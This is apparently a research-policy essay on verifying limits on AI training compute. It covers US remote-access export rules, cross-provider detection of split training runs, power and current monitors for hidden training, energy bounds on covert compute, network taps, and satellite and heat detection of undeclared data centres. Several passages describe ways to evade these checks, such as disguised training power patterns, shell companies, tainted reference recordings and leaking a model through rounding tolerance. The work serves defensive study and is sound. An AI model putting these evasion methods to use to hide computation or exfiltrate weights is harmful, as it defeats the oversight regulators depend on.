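Without waiting for the Senate, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies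 whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The supplier must keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including each customer's direct and indirect owners. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of a restricted company, so it is much harder to evade with a front company than a rule that checks only the name on the contract.

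The trigger is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in export law. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, converts this to about 750 H100s. On the usual assumptions, 750 H100s can do 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, so a run of 10^24 FLOP falls well below the trigger. The trigger counts capacity at one data centre or at linked ones, so it is less useful against a customer with several unconnected suppliers.

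The rule also applies based on a customer's nationality rather than what the customer trains. A French company could rent thousands of chips for an illegal agent without triggering the rule. The only exemption by purpose is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. A company must file a notice with BIS to use this exemption, much as the operator of an exempt run would have to declare the run under the hypothetical law.

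Commerce may not have had the authority to issue the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rule already banned such rentals to Chinese companies. These positions seem incompatible, and passing the Act would probably be the safest way to settle the question.

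### Splitting one run into many jobs

A reporting threshold gives customers a reason to stay just below it. In banking, structuring means dividing a large transaction into smaller ones to avoid a report. Seferis and Fist call the same practice with computing jobs "compute structuring". A customer might train a model in a series of short jobs, each continuing from the last, or divide the work among several accounts at once.

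Their method for detecting this builds on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which, as Seferis and Fist summarise it, gives cloud providers four roles. Providers would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, enforce the rules. Seferis and Fist rely mainly on the records, and their case rests on five assumptions:

| Assumption | How well it holds |
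|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs | Plausible for the very largest, but any provider with 290 H100s can host a run of 10^24 FLOP |
| Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and chip use while protecting privacy | They already collect most of this information |
| Providers can identify their customers | They have billing details, but the US proposal to make them verify foreign owners is unfinished |
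| Providers may report large jobs to one another or to a central body | This happens only in part, and a worldwide system would need agreement between governments |
| Developers want to finish training within about 18 months | Reasonable for companies in competition, less so for a patient violator |

The number of providers may already be a problem even for large runs. Megaspeed alone imported more than enough chips for such a run within three years of its founding.

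In the proposed method, each provider checks a job's total computation, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines, each against a separate limit. The provider classifies a job as training if it exceeds all three limits or if the customer describes it as training, and as potential training if it exceeds only one or two. The limit on total computation has to be well below the legal threshold because several jobs may belong to the same run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

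The regulator then adds up each customer's potential training jobs that ran one after another, over every possible period between the start of the earliest and the end of the latest. It also adds together jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If the combined computation or speed is over the limit, inspectors investigate the customer.

Suppose a customer runs 25 jobs of 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP each, five at each of five providers. Each provider handles about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the 10^26 threshold, but the combined records add up to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

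The limit on speed is meant to catch customers who spread the work over a long time. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that training a leading model without exceeding it would take at least three years, by which time other developers would have surpassed that model. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be about 2,600 H100s. They also argue that adding irrelevant activity to a job would still leave the totals too high, because a customer can't remove the computation that training requires.

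This approach becomes much less practical for smaller runs. If the legal limit were 10^24 FLOP, the same three-year rule would flag anyone using more than about 26 H100s. The limit for a single job, one hundredth of the legal limit, would be 10^22 FLOP, which three H100s can reach in 100 days. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms partly because few companies can afford to train the largest models. Far more customers can afford 26 chips, and the regulator would have to investigate many of them.

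Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical to implement". They base this on assumptions and did not test the method on a provider's records or against people trying to avoid detection. They also note that the public collections of job records do not represent training at the largest scale.

The only failure they find under their own assumptions is a run whose parts need to exchange almost no data. Experiments they cite had already cut communication about 500-fold, but only on models of up to a billion parameters and with four servers of eight H100s each. They think even a thousandfold reduction would leave large, regular transfers between the parts of a leading model's training run. That is plausible, since one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. But smaller models need smaller transfers, so the argument is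 weaker for smaller runs.

The identity check is probably the weakest point. The method adds up jobs by customer, so five shell companies with one owner will look like five modest customers unless somebody connects them. Better statistics can't correct for records that misidentify the customer. The November rule's search for beneficial owners would therefore be worth copying, even though that rule has a different purpose.

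Seferis and Fist also acknowledge that people can remove a published model's safety training with little compute, which a method aimed at the largest runs won't prevent. Such a method also wouldn't catch someone who used a small reinforcement learning run to turn a published model into an agent.

### Private clusters, foreign providers and privacy

Customer checks do not help when a company owns its cluster, because the company would have to report on itself. Ansari notes that providers' records do not cover privately run machines. For these clusters, the verifier has to rely on compute accounting and its own measurements.

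Providers in other countries are a separate problem, though American law may reach more of them than their locations suggest. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) draws on public information about 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of total investment, a rough measure of computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, US-operated projects accounted for 56% of investment. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5% of total investment, though this is likely an underestimate because information about China is scarce.

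A government can claim authority over its own companies when they act abroad, so the United States could require American operators to check customers in countries such as Malaysia or Spain. Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is on US soil. If US companies run 48% of the rest, American law could in principle reach about 76% of the total. This figure is rough because it combines two datasets and treats money spent or promised as working hardware.

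The 48% could also be too low. Richardson and colleagues found no named operator for 36% of the investment, and some of the unnamed operators may be American. But a legal claim does not guarantee control, because the host country may object and an operator may face contradictory orders from two governments.

Even if the 76% figure were exactly right and every American operator cooperated, the remaining 24% would equal about 5 million H100s, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock. A customer who needed 290 would have plenty of choice. An agreement that included China and the main host countries would reduce that choice much more than better checks by American companies would.

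Privacy is easier to protect when providers report usage than during an investigation. A provider can report chip-hours without opening a customer's files, although even this may reveal when a company began a major project and how large it is. Seferis and Fist suggest identifying customers by code instead of legal name. But matching jobs across providers requires each customer to have the same code everywhere, so some central body would have to know which customer each code belongs to.

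To prove that a flagged job was an exempt run, a customer would have to reveal its code and data, which providers do not normally collect. Seferis and Fist, relying on Heim and colleagues, say that secure hardware could confirm facts about the code and data without disclosing them. They say the technology exists, but that chipmakers would need two to four years to build it into AI chips and servers.

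## Measuring power and traffic inside a known data centre

At a privately owned cluster, the verifier has to take its own measurements. It can try to find out whether anyone is training a model there and how much the chips have computed. A power meter looks promising for detecting training but poor for measuring the amount of computation, which is a problem for a law whose limits are in FLOP.

The easiest readings to collect come from the chips themselves, because Nvidia's chips already report their own power use, memory use and activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used only these readings to sort work into training, inference and non-AI computing, with 98.2% accuracy across several generations of Nvidia hardware. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) report in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that accuracy fell to between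 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. A more basic problem is that the readings pass through chips and software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator might be able to falsify them.

A meter clamped around a power cable avoids this. The verifier can choose it, install it in an existing building and seal it against tampering. The operator still decides what the chips do, and so influences what the meter records, but it can't edit the readings.

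Such a sensor can sit close to a chip or at the building's supply. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe around the power cables of a single chip and took about ten million readings a second. Kimpson and his co-authors report that the readings identified training with 97% accuracy, and that four disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. They doubt that a real agreement would allow such close access to every chip, and expect meters on a rack or a whole building instead, taking perhaps ten readings a second.

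Ansari considers building-level power monitoring usable today for coarse detection, because sites already meter their electricity. But he notes that a high reading could equally come from a climate simulation. In April 2026 he knew of no published study that measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Researchers have since begun to publish false-alarm rates, but only from simulations and single chips.

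### The rhythm of synchronous training

When many chips train one model, they usually work in step, which is known as synchronous training. Each chip processes its share of the data, then all of them exchange updates before starting the next batch. The chips draw more power while calculating than while exchanging updates, so the building's power draw rises and falls with each cycle, which takes about a second. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, calculation fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

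Inference has no such steady rhythm. Requests arrive at irregular times, and the software that serves them changes the mix of requests at every step, so the power fluctuations are spread over many frequencies.

The rhythm of a real training run drifts, so a test that looks for one strong frequency often misses it. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. In simulations, a fixed-frequency test found 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it wandered by 0.4 cycles a second.

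Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, where the signal is also a faint tone that drifts. Their tracker works on five minutes of readings at a time:

1. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping pieces, each 16 seconds long.
2. For each piece, it measures the strength of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the typical strength in that piece.
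3. It picks one frequency in each piece so as to form the strongest path through all 36, with a penalty for jumping between frequencies.
4. It reports training if the score of this path is above a threshold.

The score is

score = (sum of strengths along the path − sum of jumps) ÷ number of pieces

where each strength is a logarithm and each jump is the number of frequency steps between one piece and the next. A real training rhythm scores well because the path can bend gradually to follow it. Inference also produces strong frequencies here and there, but they are scattered, so a path that tries to collect them loses most of what it gains in penalties.

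The researchers set the threshold to give a false alarm in 1% of five-minute windows without a large training run. When the operator made no attempt to hide, the tracker detected every run if the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested. A theoretically optimal test would have raised the detection rate by at most 4 percentage points.

A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A billing meter that records a total every half hour would not show the cycle.

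### From five minutes to a whole day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window means about three false alarms a day at an honest site. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from successive windows. For each window they calculate p, the share of simulated honest windows that scored at least as high, and convert it into a multiplier:

multiplier = 1 ÷ (2√p)

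They multiply these together as the day goes on and raise an alarm if the running product passes 1,000. A fairly suspicious window, with a p of 0.01, multiplies the product by 5, while an ordinary one, with a p of 0.5, multiplies it by about 0.7. Five windows in a row at 0.01 would therefore trigger an alarm after 25 minutes.

At an honest site the multiplier averages 1, so the total behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000. The false-alarm rate for a whole run should therefore stay below 0.1%, provided the windows at an honest site are independent. A simulation of 2,000 honest days produced three false alarms, which is consistent with that target. Real false alarms might cluster, for instance if a machine with a regular cycle ran for weeks, and the guarantee would then be weaker.

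The daily test matters most when an operator is trying to hide training. The researchers first tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the tracker still found at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. A later variant, the strongest disguise they found, hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows. The daily test combines evidence from many windows, so it still caught 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

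Longer monitoring would catch few of the remaining 13%. In nearly all of them, the windows looked so much like those of an honest site that the running total did not grow on average. A three-month run of this kind could go entirely unnoticed.

Disguising a training run would take much more compute, though. In a small experiment, the strongest disguise needed 93% more compute to train a model to the same quality, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the training to suit it. With a 93% increase, a run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 560 H100s instead of 290 for 100 days, so an operator that evades the power meter has to find more chips that nobody else has counted. Another disguise needed 267% more compute, and the test still detected every run that used it within six hours. These figures come from a model with 30 million parameters, and nobody knows whether they would be similar for one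 with 70 billion.

### What the tracker would see at a real site

All these detection rates come from simulated power traces. The simulation of training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the simulation of inference themselves and have not checked it against a real data centre. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, honest sites will trigger more alarms.

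The tests also used hidden runs that drew a large share of the metered power. In the main tests, the hidden run accounted for 90% of the peak power of all the AI work behind the meter. The lowest share tested was 20%, and the tracker still found every run. A 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP uses only about 0.3% of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, far below the shares tested.

More meters would help. If one meter covered all 290 chips in that run and no more than about 1,450 chips in total, the run would be back at a 20% share. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 70 such meters, each with its own chance of a false alarm. The meters would also have to sit between the chips and any equipment that smooths the site's demand on the electricity grid.

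Regular fluctuations can also have causes other than training. The power-management system of an Nvidia A100 produces fluctuations at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second whenever the chip's load varies, and some kinds of bulk inference repeat regularly enough to resemble training. An alarm therefore justifies inspecting the site but does not prove a violation.

Exempt training is a bigger difficulty for the hypothetical law. If an operator has declared a large training run for a predictor, the meter will show a training rhythm every day even if the operator is breaking no law. The tracker can't show whether a second, undeclared run is contributing to that rhythm, or how large any run is. It would be most useful at clusters that are supposed to do only inference. A regime could create more of these clusters by requiring operators to keep exempt training on separately metered chips, though operators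 would lose some freedom to move work around.

### Comparing a chip's current with its declared work

A verifier can look for anything that doesn't resemble the declared work, rather than for signs of training. This suits a register, where failing to declare work is itself the violation. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the idea on real hardware.

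He clamped a coil around a power cable on one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current about 200,000 times a second, for a total of 23.4 hours. At different times the chip was idle, ran inference on a small language model with 168 million parameters, trained that model or did non-AI work. Software then reduced each five-second stretch of the recording to 25 numbers that describe the current's fluctuations.

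The detector learned only from recordings of declared work, which meant idling, reading prompts and generating answers. It used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits windows of the recordings into groups at random. A window that is unlike the others tends to end up alone after a few splits, which gives it a high score. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the threshold so that 5% of their windows scored above it. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five successive windows were over the threshold.

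The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. These windows came from the data Kimpson used to develop the method, so the figure may be somewhat too high. On a separate test day, he placed training episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes among declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 of those he scored, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

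The monitor also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm came. The chip ran declared inference for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms in that time, but such a short recording can't rule out a true rate as high as six an hour. A verifier mostly needs to know how the monitor performs on busy chips, and measuring that would take much longer recordings.

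The disguises were also not designed to defeat this detector, and they did not include the one that had been hardest to detect in earlier studies. That disguise reduced the detection rate of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to between 48% and 88%, although a second test brought it back to at least 98%.

### Why the reference recording must be honest

The method requires a complete and honest recording of declared work, made on the operator's own chips. If the recording leaves something out, the failure is usually obvious. When Kimpson removed everything except answer generation from the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A monitor with that many false alarms is useless, but the verifier can tell that it needs fixing.

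Training during the reference recording is more dangerous. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, detection of one hidden run dropped to zero, with no increase in false alarms to reveal the problem. The verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording closely enough to be sure the operator wasn't training during it.

Kimpson also recommends occasionally testing the monitor with work that the verifier knows to be training. This catches only some failures. When 5% of the threshold recordings were training, the monitor missed the hidden run entirely but still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. The test therefore has to resemble the sort of training that someone would try to hide.

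Recordings also go out of date. When the reference came from a single short session, the method wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days, so the verifier should record over several days. The reference has to include every kind of declared work, so recording could become a considerable burden for a company that serves dozens of models. Kimpson did not test how well the method works as more kinds of work are added, or whether one probe can cover several chips.

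An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was correctly in alarm for 99.8% of the time the chip spent on undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to investigate but may have an innocent explanation.

### How much hidden computation a power reading allows

A verifier cannot accurately count a chip's operations by dividing its total energy use by a fixed energy per operation, because the energy per operation varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a companion study, measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an Nvidia A100. Most of this 25-fold range comes from the number format, since operations on more precise numbers use more energy. The values being multiplied change the energy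 by a further factor of nearly two.

The study calculates how much hidden computation a power reading cannot rule out. This amount, β, is a fraction of the machine's maximum computing rate in the declared number format. A β of 0.1 means that hidden work equal to 10% of that maximum could go unnoticed.

The total energy used over a period is

E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E_0

where C_d is the number of declared operations, C_h is the number of hidden ones, r_d and r_h are the energy each kind uses per operation, and E_0 is overhead such as idle power and cooling. The verifier knows C_d from the declaration and E from the meter. It can object only if E is higher than an honest operator could have needed, which is

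r_d,max × C_d + E_0,max

The most hidden work fits under this limit if the declared work and the overhead in fact used as little energy as possible, and the hidden work did too. Putting those values into the first equation and solving for C_h gives

C_h ≤ [(r_d,max − r_d,min) × C_d + (E_0,max − E_0,min)] ÷ r_h,min

In words, the uncertainty about what the declared work and the overhead should have cost is a supply of energy that hidden work can use. Dividing by the machine's full capacity turns this into

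energy limit = s × h + b

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work takes up, s is the uncertainty in energy per declared operation divided by r_h,min, and b is the corresponding term for overhead.

Hidden work also needs time on the chips. Declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, so the rest can hold at most

capacity limit = γ × (1 − h)

where γ is how many times faster the chip runs in the hidden work's number format than in the declared one. β is whichever of the two limits is smaller. More declared work provides more cover in the energy total but leaves less time for anything else, so the worst case is where the two limits are equal:

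β = γ × (s + b) ÷ (s + γ)

For the A100, the study assumes that the verifier can confirm the declared number format, which narrows the energy per declared operation to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. Hidden operations might use as little as 0.51 picojoules each. This makes s about 2.14 and b about 0.26. With γ equal to 2, β is 1.16 when the declared work uses 42% of capacity.

A chip doing declared work at 42% of its full speed could also do hidden work equal to 116% of its full-speed capacity without the energy total looking suspicious. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work uses a number format that runs twice as fast as the 16-bit format used for the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues think the faster format is unsuitable for training a leading model from scratch. If the hidden work also has to use the 16-bit format, the figure falls to 66%.

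By the same formula, once declared work uses 42% or more of capacity, the verifier learns nothing from the meter beyond what counting chips and hours already showed. Large training runs tend to use around 40%, so at an ordinary busy cluster the energy total may be almost useless for bounding the amount of hidden work.

A β of 1.16 is an upper bound that perhaps no real schedule could reach, since it combines the worst value of every factor at once. But in experiments on pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one with hidden work and one without, the hidden work reached 41% of capacity. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

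### Lowering the bound

The verifier can do much better if it has more than a meter. Each row of this table adds one piece of information or one assumption to those above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work should use, from repeating it on the verifier's own chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two realistic AI workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
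| The chips were busy throughout, which narrows the range of possible overhead | 0.059 |

The lower rows depend on conditions that are hard to meet. Repeating the declared work gives the right energy figure only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for establishing this is ready for use. Without that knowledge, β stays at about 1. The third row also depends on an assumption about what a violator would run, which the verifier cannot enforce. Reaching a β of 0.059 therefore requires both a method that isn't ready yet and a violator who behaves as assumed.

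For a sense of scale, these values can be applied to clusters of H100s running for 90 days:

| Cluster | Full-speed capacity (FLOP) | Hidden work not excluded if β is 1.16 | If β is 0.059 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 7.8 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10,000 H100s | 7.8 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 100,000 H100s | 7.8 × 10^26 | 9.0 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 |

This is an extrapolation, because the measurements come from individual A100s and the study gives no formula for many chips that share power and cooling. On these figures, energy readings could rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP only in a cluster of fewer than about 110 H100s in the worst case, or about 2,200 in the best case. Even the best value leaves 5.9% of capacity unexplained, slightly more than the 5 percentage points of uncertainty that made compute accounting difficult.

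### Recording traffic and repeating declared work

The calculation of β assumes that the declared work happened. If an operator declares inference it never ran, it can use the energy and chip time attributed to that inference for something else. A power meter can't detect this, but network traffic records could.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes attaching devices called network taps to the cables that connect AI servers to the outside world. A tap converts all the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the original data, and it can't practically be used to recover that data. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.

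Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The operator feeds that data into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre. The computers check that the data matches the hashes, repeat the declared computation with the same model and input, and compare the result with the recorded output. Neither the customers' data nor the model leaves the building, and the verifier normally learns only that the records passed.

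If the operator can't produce matching data, it fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the declaration may be false or there may have been a technical fault, so inspectors have to find out which. As with a register of chips, inspectors can detect even a small share of false records by checking a random sample of a few thousand.

Each side would run the checks on its own computers and compare the answers. Cankaya sees little hope of building a computer that rival states would both trust, since nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The shared parts would be devices such as optical splitters, which are little more than fused strands of glass and are easy to inspect. He wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%.

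He also worries that a violator could blame a failed check on a malfunction. The system will deter nobody if inspectors accept that excuse too readily, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every fault as cheating. He suggests that, before the agreement starts, the parties measure how often compliant systems fail and settle how an investigation would proceed.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design for the data centre's outer connection, intended to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. The device would not prevent a hidden run or detect one in progress, but it would make it harder to send the finished model out through the monitored cables. Guards would still have to make sure that nobody carried the model out on a drive.

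Both designs depend on repeating AI computations closely. Small differences in how chips round numbers can change a model's output, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatch, and a dishonest operator could use that tolerance to smuggle out information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully busy cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days or a 140 GB model in about eight hours. Exact repetition would remove the problem, and they cite recent systems that come close to it.

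Nobody has yet validated the device on real hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. The researchers point to commercial equipment that already does similar jobs at high speed, so closing this gap looks more like an engineering task than a fundamental obstacle.

Traffic records and power readings would cover some of each other's weaknesses. Repeating a sample of declared work can show that the work took place and how much energy it should have used. This information lowers β from 1.16 to 0.34 if the clock speed is known. The power or current monitor can then be used to look for activity that the declared work doesn't explain.

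### Reinforcement learning

None of these detectors has a reported detection rate for reinforcement learning, the stage that matters most to a rule against agentic training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated pre-training-style runs, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and inference. Kimpson's recordings on the H200 used ordinary fine-tuning. Gargiulo and Kulp, and Rahman and Tajdari, give headline accuracies for training as one broad category.

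Results from ordinary training may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the model generates attempts by running inference. By the earlier rule of thumb, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic, but it usually uses the chip inefficiently. If generation reaches 5% of peak speed and the parameter update reaches 40%, generation takes up about 73% of the chip's time. These utilisation figures are illustrative, but a run that does most of its arithmetic in parameter updates could still spend most of its time looking like inference.

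This could weaken the tracker considerably. If each round of generation and updating takes ten minutes, with 2.7 spent on the update, some of the tracker's five-minute windows would contain no training and the others would be at most about half training. The daily test might still add up enough evidence to raise an alarm, but nobody has tried it.

An operator can also generate attempts on one group of chips and update the model on another, as some developers do for efficiency. The first group would then look like inference servers all day. Only the second, smaller group could show the power pattern of training, and a building-level meter might miss it.

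The current monitor may work better. It uses five-second windows, and in its test it detected every short episode of training placed among inference, a pattern similar to reinforcement learning. But the test used one chip and a very small model. A large run would spread each update over many chips, and its generation stage would still match the recordings of declared inference.

Traffic records can also help distinguish serving customers from reinforcement learning, because customers' requests and the answers to them cross the cluster's boundary, while the attempts generated in reinforcement learning can stay inside. If an operator says its chips were answering customers, a large shortage of requests or answers in the records would be suspicious. This wouldn't help if the operator declared the generation as internal work, such as testing a model or writing data for an exempt predictor. Repeating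 a sample would confirm that the model had generated the text, but the verifier would still need to find out whether anyone had used that text to train an agent.

Kimpson and colleagues plan to replace their simulated traces with measurements from many chips training together, once they have the hardware. If they included a reinforcement learning run, verifiers would have their first real evidence on the kind of training the law is about.

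## Finding data centres that nobody declared

A verifier can install a power meter or a network tap only at an address it knows. The owner of a hidden site will have kept its chips off the register, perhaps by buying them from smugglers. To find the site, the verifier has to notice the building, its heat, its electricity supply or the owner's equipment orders, or hear about it from someone who knows.

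The physical signals get weaker as the site gets smaller:

| Signal | What it shows | Where it stops working, roughly | What else looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Construction, cooling equipment, substations | Below 50 to 100 MW | Warehouses, factories, legal data centres |
| Infrared images | Whether a building is giving off heat | Below about 4 MW | Bakeries, foundries, cold stores |
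| Grid connections and generators | How much power a site could draw | Below about 4 MW | Factories, cryptocurrency mines |
| Purchases of specialised parts | That someone is equipping a cluster | Below a few thousand chips | Legal data centres, scientific supercomputers |

The limit for photographs comes from a published study. The other limits are rough judgements based on how much power and equipment a site needs, and they could be far off.

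### Satellite photographs

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) examines satellite images of two data centres: one then under construction in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The study covers only "hyperscale" sites, which can draw at least 50 to 100 MW. At 1.4 kW per H100, 50 MW can power about 36,000 chips, enough to do 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A 40 MW site could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time, but it falls just below the study's range.

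In images that show details as small as 50 cm, an analyst can usually pick out the main hall, a very large building with a flat, pale roof. Cooling towers have rows of big round fans, while air-cooled chillers look like boxes with many small ones. Backup generators appear as thin rectangles lined up along the walls. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

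A violator could hide or leave out much of this. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors anyway, substations in hot countries often do too, and power cables can run underground. A hidden site doesn't need backup generators, because a training run can resume from its last saved copy after a power cut.

Construction is harder to hide. At Ajman, an image from 3 May 2024 shows fenced construction yards, five months before the builder, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. A verifier could check an operator's declarations in the same way. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of servers the hall will hold.

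Data centres typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so a verifier who spots a large new site early could have more than a year to investigate. A violator who installs chips in an existing factory gives much less warning.

The analyst also read the Ajman images with hindsight, knowing where the data centre was and looking back through the archive. Without that knowledge, the yards visible in May 2024 could have been for almost any large building. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even hyperscale sites without knowing their locations first, because the buildings may look too generic.

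A government could afford a search. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one set covering all of China would cost at least $144 million, and many areas would need repeat images because of cloud. Sorting the results is the bigger problem. Suppose a country has 50,000 large flat-roofed buildings and one of them is a hidden data centre. Software that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would leave analysts about 500 false alarms to investigate. The study describes automatic detection as still mostly conceptual.

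### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power the site can use. Epoch AI uses this method for its Frontier Data Centers Hub, a public database released in November 2025 that covers more than a dozen very large sites. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's analysts count the chillers and cooling towers, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove and convert that into total power. They combine the result with permits and company statements to estimate computing capacity.

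For Colossus, this method gives a range of about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published expected capacity of 300 MW. At 1.4 kW per H100, that is 143,000 to 357,000 chips. The two ends differ by 214,000 chips, which could do 7.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Satellite images therefore can't show whether the owner of a known site has added a few thousand undeclared chips, or even a few tens of thousands.

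Much of the uncertainty comes from things satellite images don't show, such as how fast the fans are turning. Epoch AI fills these gaps with typical industry values. Some Amazon data centres have no clear cooling equipment outside, so the method would not work on them.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research AI and computing power, argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The wide range for Colossus largely supports them. The study still seems right in its more modest claim that images are good for checking construction and visible equipment, and good enough for a broad estimate of capacity.

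The study's author helped label the hub's images, so the study is not an independent test of the hub. Both projects also look mostly at sites whose owners don't hide them. Companies often want investors to know how much they are building, and they have no reason to bury cables or disguise a roof. Measuring the detection rate for hidden sites would require a different experiment, in which one team conceals data centres among other buildings and another team tries to find them.

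### Heat

It is hard to tell from photographs whether a finished data centre is in use, because the main visible activity is staff parking their cars. Infrared images could show this better. The Federation of American Scientists leaves them for future research, but points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026. It can show heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which is fine enough to distinguish a hot building from its neighbours.

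The heat from a small data centre might be hard to detect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a site draws 0.4 MW, enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and occupies a building with a roof of 5,000 square metres. If all its heat left evenly through the roof, each square metre would give off 80 watts, whereas midday sun delivers about 1,000. The building would be easier to see at night, but so would other buildings that give off heat, such as bakeries. A 4 MW site in the same building would give off 800 watts per square metre. A 40 MW site would give off 8,000, which would be conspicuous even by day unless the owner sent the heat into a river or lake.

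Infrared images can't show what produced the heat. They would be most useful for checking a building already under suspicion, such as a supposedly empty warehouse that stays warm all winter.

### Electricity and equipment

At Colossus, the local utility had labelled a satellite image with the capacities of two substations, one of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists saw a third substation about as large as the 150 MW one and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's plan to deliver another 150 MW fitted this estimate well. The estimate worked because the utility had already given the capacity of a similar substation next door.

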